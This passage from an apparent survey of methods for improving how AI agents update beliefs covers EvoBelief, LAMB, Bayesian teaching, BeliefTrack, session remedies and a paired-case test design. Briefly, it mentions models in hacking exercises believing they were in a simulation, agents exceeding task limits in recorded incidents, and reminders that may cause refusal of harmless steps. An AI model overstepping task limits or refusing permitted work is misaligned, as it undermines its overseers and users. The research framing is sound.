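On 134 such tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, EvoBelief raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 43% to 66% and GPT-5.4's from 45% to 76%. When the agents could also retrieve past observations from memory, the gains shrank to 11 and 22 percentage points, so the rules partly duplicated what memory provided.

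The researchers also changed which key opened a door in a grid game after 20 of 40 episodes, without telling the agent. On the version with the most hidden rules, EvoBelief solved 62% of episodes before the change and 95% after it, while the control solved none. EvoBelief's rate was lower at first because the agent spent many early episodes on experiments. Without experiments, success stayed at the control's level because the important rules never gained enough support.

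The rules are based on counts, which suit environments that respond the same way every time. If a lookup tool fails at random 5% of the time, a single failure could narrow a good rule. Wang, Yuan and their co-authors acknowledge that environments with random failures need statistical tests, and that risky experiments need limits or human approval. The developers also had to write a separate interface for each environment.

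Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, store beliefs as lists of numbers instead of sentences. One part holds what the agent has found, and eight others hold rival hypotheses, each with a weight. After every action, the software compares how well each hypothesis predicted the outcome with the average for all of them. Suppose a laptop may be on the bed, in the drawer or on the shelf, and the agent opens the drawer and finds it empty. With invented probabilities for that outcome, the scores are:

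| Hypothesis | Probability of an empty drawer | Log probability | Score relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 95% | −0.05 | +0.98 |
| drawer | 5% | −3.00 | −1.96 |
| shelf | 95% | −0.05 | +0.98 |

The two scores differ by 2.94, which is the log of the likelihood ratio, 19. LAMB passes the scores to a trained network that revises the hypotheses and their weights, rather than adding the difference to the log odds as in Bayes' rule.

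LAMB, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, completed 92.5% of its ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions. PABU, which unlike LAMB keeps a written summary, completed 86.5%. On ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, LAMB scored 83.5% and PABU 61.5%. About 20% of PABU's actions in ALFWorld repeated something that had already failed, while LAMB never did this. Gemini 3 Flash, which read its whole history, beat LAMB on ALFWorld with 97.5% but scored 72.5% on ScienceWorld.

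Removing the rival hypotheses from LAMB lowered its ALFWorld score to 86%, and hiding the whole belief record from the part that chooses actions lowered it to 80%, so most of its success doesn't depend on the record. LAMB also needs training in a simulator that reveals the true state of the world, and a developer can't easily read its beliefs. EvoBelief scored lower on ALFWorld, but the two studies used different models, tasks and step limits, and only LAMB trained its model for the tasks, so the scores don't show which method is better.

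### Training a model to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds, and learns after each round which flight the user wanted. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program can calculate the exact posterior over them. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without task-specific training often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

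The researchers trained two versions of each of three small open models, one to imitate an assistant that always knew the right answer and one to imitate the Bayesian program, whose early recommendations were often wrong because it had little evidence. The table shows the models' accuracy after the fifth round, when the Bayesian program scored 81% and guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
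|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The model probably learned more from imperfect guesses because they reflected what the evidence so far supported. An assistant that picks the right flight in the first round is using information the model doesn't have. The improvement also carried over to hotel recommendations and to shopping for real products, where an exact Bayesian program is impractical.

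*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what the training changed in Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian program's guesses chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The order of the evidence made no significant difference. When the version trained on guesses disagreed with the program, it tended to choose the program's second choice over its third. Transplanting its internal beliefs into the other version improved that version's choices, but did not make them as good as its own. The training therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it used them.

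The simulated users in training always chose the flight that best fitted their preferences. Real people make odd choices and change their minds, so a model trained this way might infer too much from a single choice.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, trained directly against errors in both directions. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, has two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model works out a hidden rule about triples of numbers, and in the other it finds a fault in an electrical circuit. At each turn, it must list exactly the explanations that the evidence still allows. The benchmark counts three kinds of failure:

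- A *failed stay* is a wrong answer after new evidence that should change nothing.
- A *failed update* is a wrong answer after a correction to earlier evidence.
- A *failed isolation* is an answer that goes wrong only when the researchers add irrelevant text, such as flattery, time pressure or an appeal to authority.

In a pilot study with irrelevant text, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates of 20% to 47%. The researchers used reinforcement learning for training, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was the overlap between the model's list and the correct one. If only fault C is possible and the model lists C and F, the reward is one half. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B on the number puzzles, then on the circuits.

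| Version | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47% / 43% | 60% / 63% | 84% / 95% |
| Detailed instructions in the prompt | 49% / 47% | 69% / 64% | 81% / 81% |
| Trained on number puzzles | 6% / 20% | 8% / 21% | 19% / 35% |
| Trained on circuits | 31% / 12% | 34% / 16% | 42% / 16% |

These rates look high partly because a case counts as failed if any of three runs fails. If the runs are independent, a 60% rate means each run fails about 26% of the time.

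Training on either puzzle improved performance on the other, and it reduced failed isolation even though the training examples contained no irrelevant text. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed. But both puzzles have exact answers, and the benchmark defines in advance what counts as evidence. In real work, an appeal to authority may come from someone who knows the answer. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too much could ignore legitimate feedback.

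### Changing the session

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt and tools, but general advice on updating doesn't seem to be enough. The BeliefTrack instructions to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore noise and recheck every explanation raised four of the six failure rates in the table.

Specific facts, such as the date and its source, should help more. Researchers have tested this only in part. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models could repeat the year in their prompt while using grammar that implied a different year. It also seems sensible for developers to list what nobody has confirmed, such as whether a database is live, instead of asserting that it is a practice copy. This suggestion is an inference from the hacking exercises, where a false statement about internet access supported the models' belief that they were in a simulation.

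The agent also needs a way to check its beliefs. In the grid game, EvoBelief gained nothing without experiments. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be permission to print a library's installed version or to query a server without changing anything. Nobody has shown that the benefit is as large there.

Before a consequential step, the developer's software could show the key evidence to a fresh copy of the model, without the session history. Anthropic's experiments showed that copies of Mythos 5 judged outputs very differently when they saw only those outputs. But the researchers didn't test whether passing the copy's judgement back to the working agent would have stopped it, so this proposal is an inference from their results. A copy can also overreact, because it hasn't seen earlier evidence that might explain an odd result. The developer could reduce that risk by including a neutral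 list of established facts.

The software could also repeat the limits of the task just before such a step. Anthropic tested this in reruns of recorded incidents and found that reminders worked best immediately before the action. It is unknown whether they keep working after dozens of repetitions in ordinary sessions.

### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on where the agent goes wrong. Training it to update its beliefs better won't help if it never sees a finding, and a better formula for weighing evidence won't help if it believes the finding but doesn't act on it. The table compares the options, and most of its last column is inferred from how each method works.

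| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDiscovery's formula | how the prior and the evidence combine | about 60 model calls per hypothesis | under-updating on strong evidence |
| EvoBelief | which lessons the agent reuses across tasks | experiments and a custom interface | dropping good rules when results are noisy |
| LAMB | what the agent remembers within a task | training in a simulator with known answers | trusting a wrong hypothesis in unfamiliar settings |
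| Bayesian teaching | the model's own updating | a training task with an exact solution | over-updating on inconsistent choices |
| BeliefTrack training | when the model changes its answer | puzzles with an automatic checker | ignoring legitimate feedback |
| Fresh copy of the model | who judges the evidence | an extra call before important steps | overreacting to evidence seen out of context |
| Repeated limits | how recently the agent has seen its instructions | a longer prompt | refusing harmless steps near the limit |

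### A test with paired cases

Before adopting any of these changes, a developer should test whether the agent now distinguishes strong evidence from weak or has simply become more trusting or more suspicious. One way is to write each test case in two versions, one where the agent should act on the claim and one where it should hold back, and to keep them as alike as possible in length, wording and position in the session.

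| Claim | The agent should update | The agent should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| `applymap` is gone | calling it on a DataFrame raises an error | a user vaguely remembers a change |
| the customer records have moved | the new server returns records the agent already knows | an unsigned note gives an address that the agent can't check |
| the lookup tool is broken | it fails three times, hours apart, on different records | it fails three times during one network outage |

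Holding back can include a quick check, but the developer should count checks separately. Otherwise, an agent that asks about everything would do well in the last column.

The next table shows invented results for six agents. The "ordinary test" has 80 cases in which the agent should update and 20 in which it should not. The "pairs" column gives the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right, assuming its errors in the two versions are independent.

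| Agent | Updates when it should | Holds back when it should | Ordinary test | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always follows the context | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| never follows the context | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| decides by coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| updates too easily | 98% | 40% | 86% | 39% |
| updates too reluctantly | 40% | 98% | 52% | 39% |
| distinguishes well | 90% | 80% | 88% | 72% |

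The agent that updates too easily scores only two points below the one that distinguishes well on the ordinary test, but 33 points below it on the pairs. An agent that always or never follows the context scores zero on the pairs. The agent that updates too easily and the one that updates too reluctantly both score 39% on the pairs, so the developer should report the two rates alongside the paired score to show the direction of the error.

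The test should score what the agent does as well as what it says, and place some evidence late in a long session. It should use cases the developer kept out of training, as BeliefTrack does with its rules and faults. A score of 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points with 50 pairs and about 6 points with 200.

Some test cases should also continue after the agent has updated. *AGM-Bench*, a test of how models revise beliefs in 2,400 artificial scenarios, found that seven frontier models readily accepted new information but often changed unrelated beliefs too. They also tended to keep retracted information. In the server example, the developer could have the administrator withdraw the announcement, then check that the agent returns to the old address and still remembers which version of pandas is installed.
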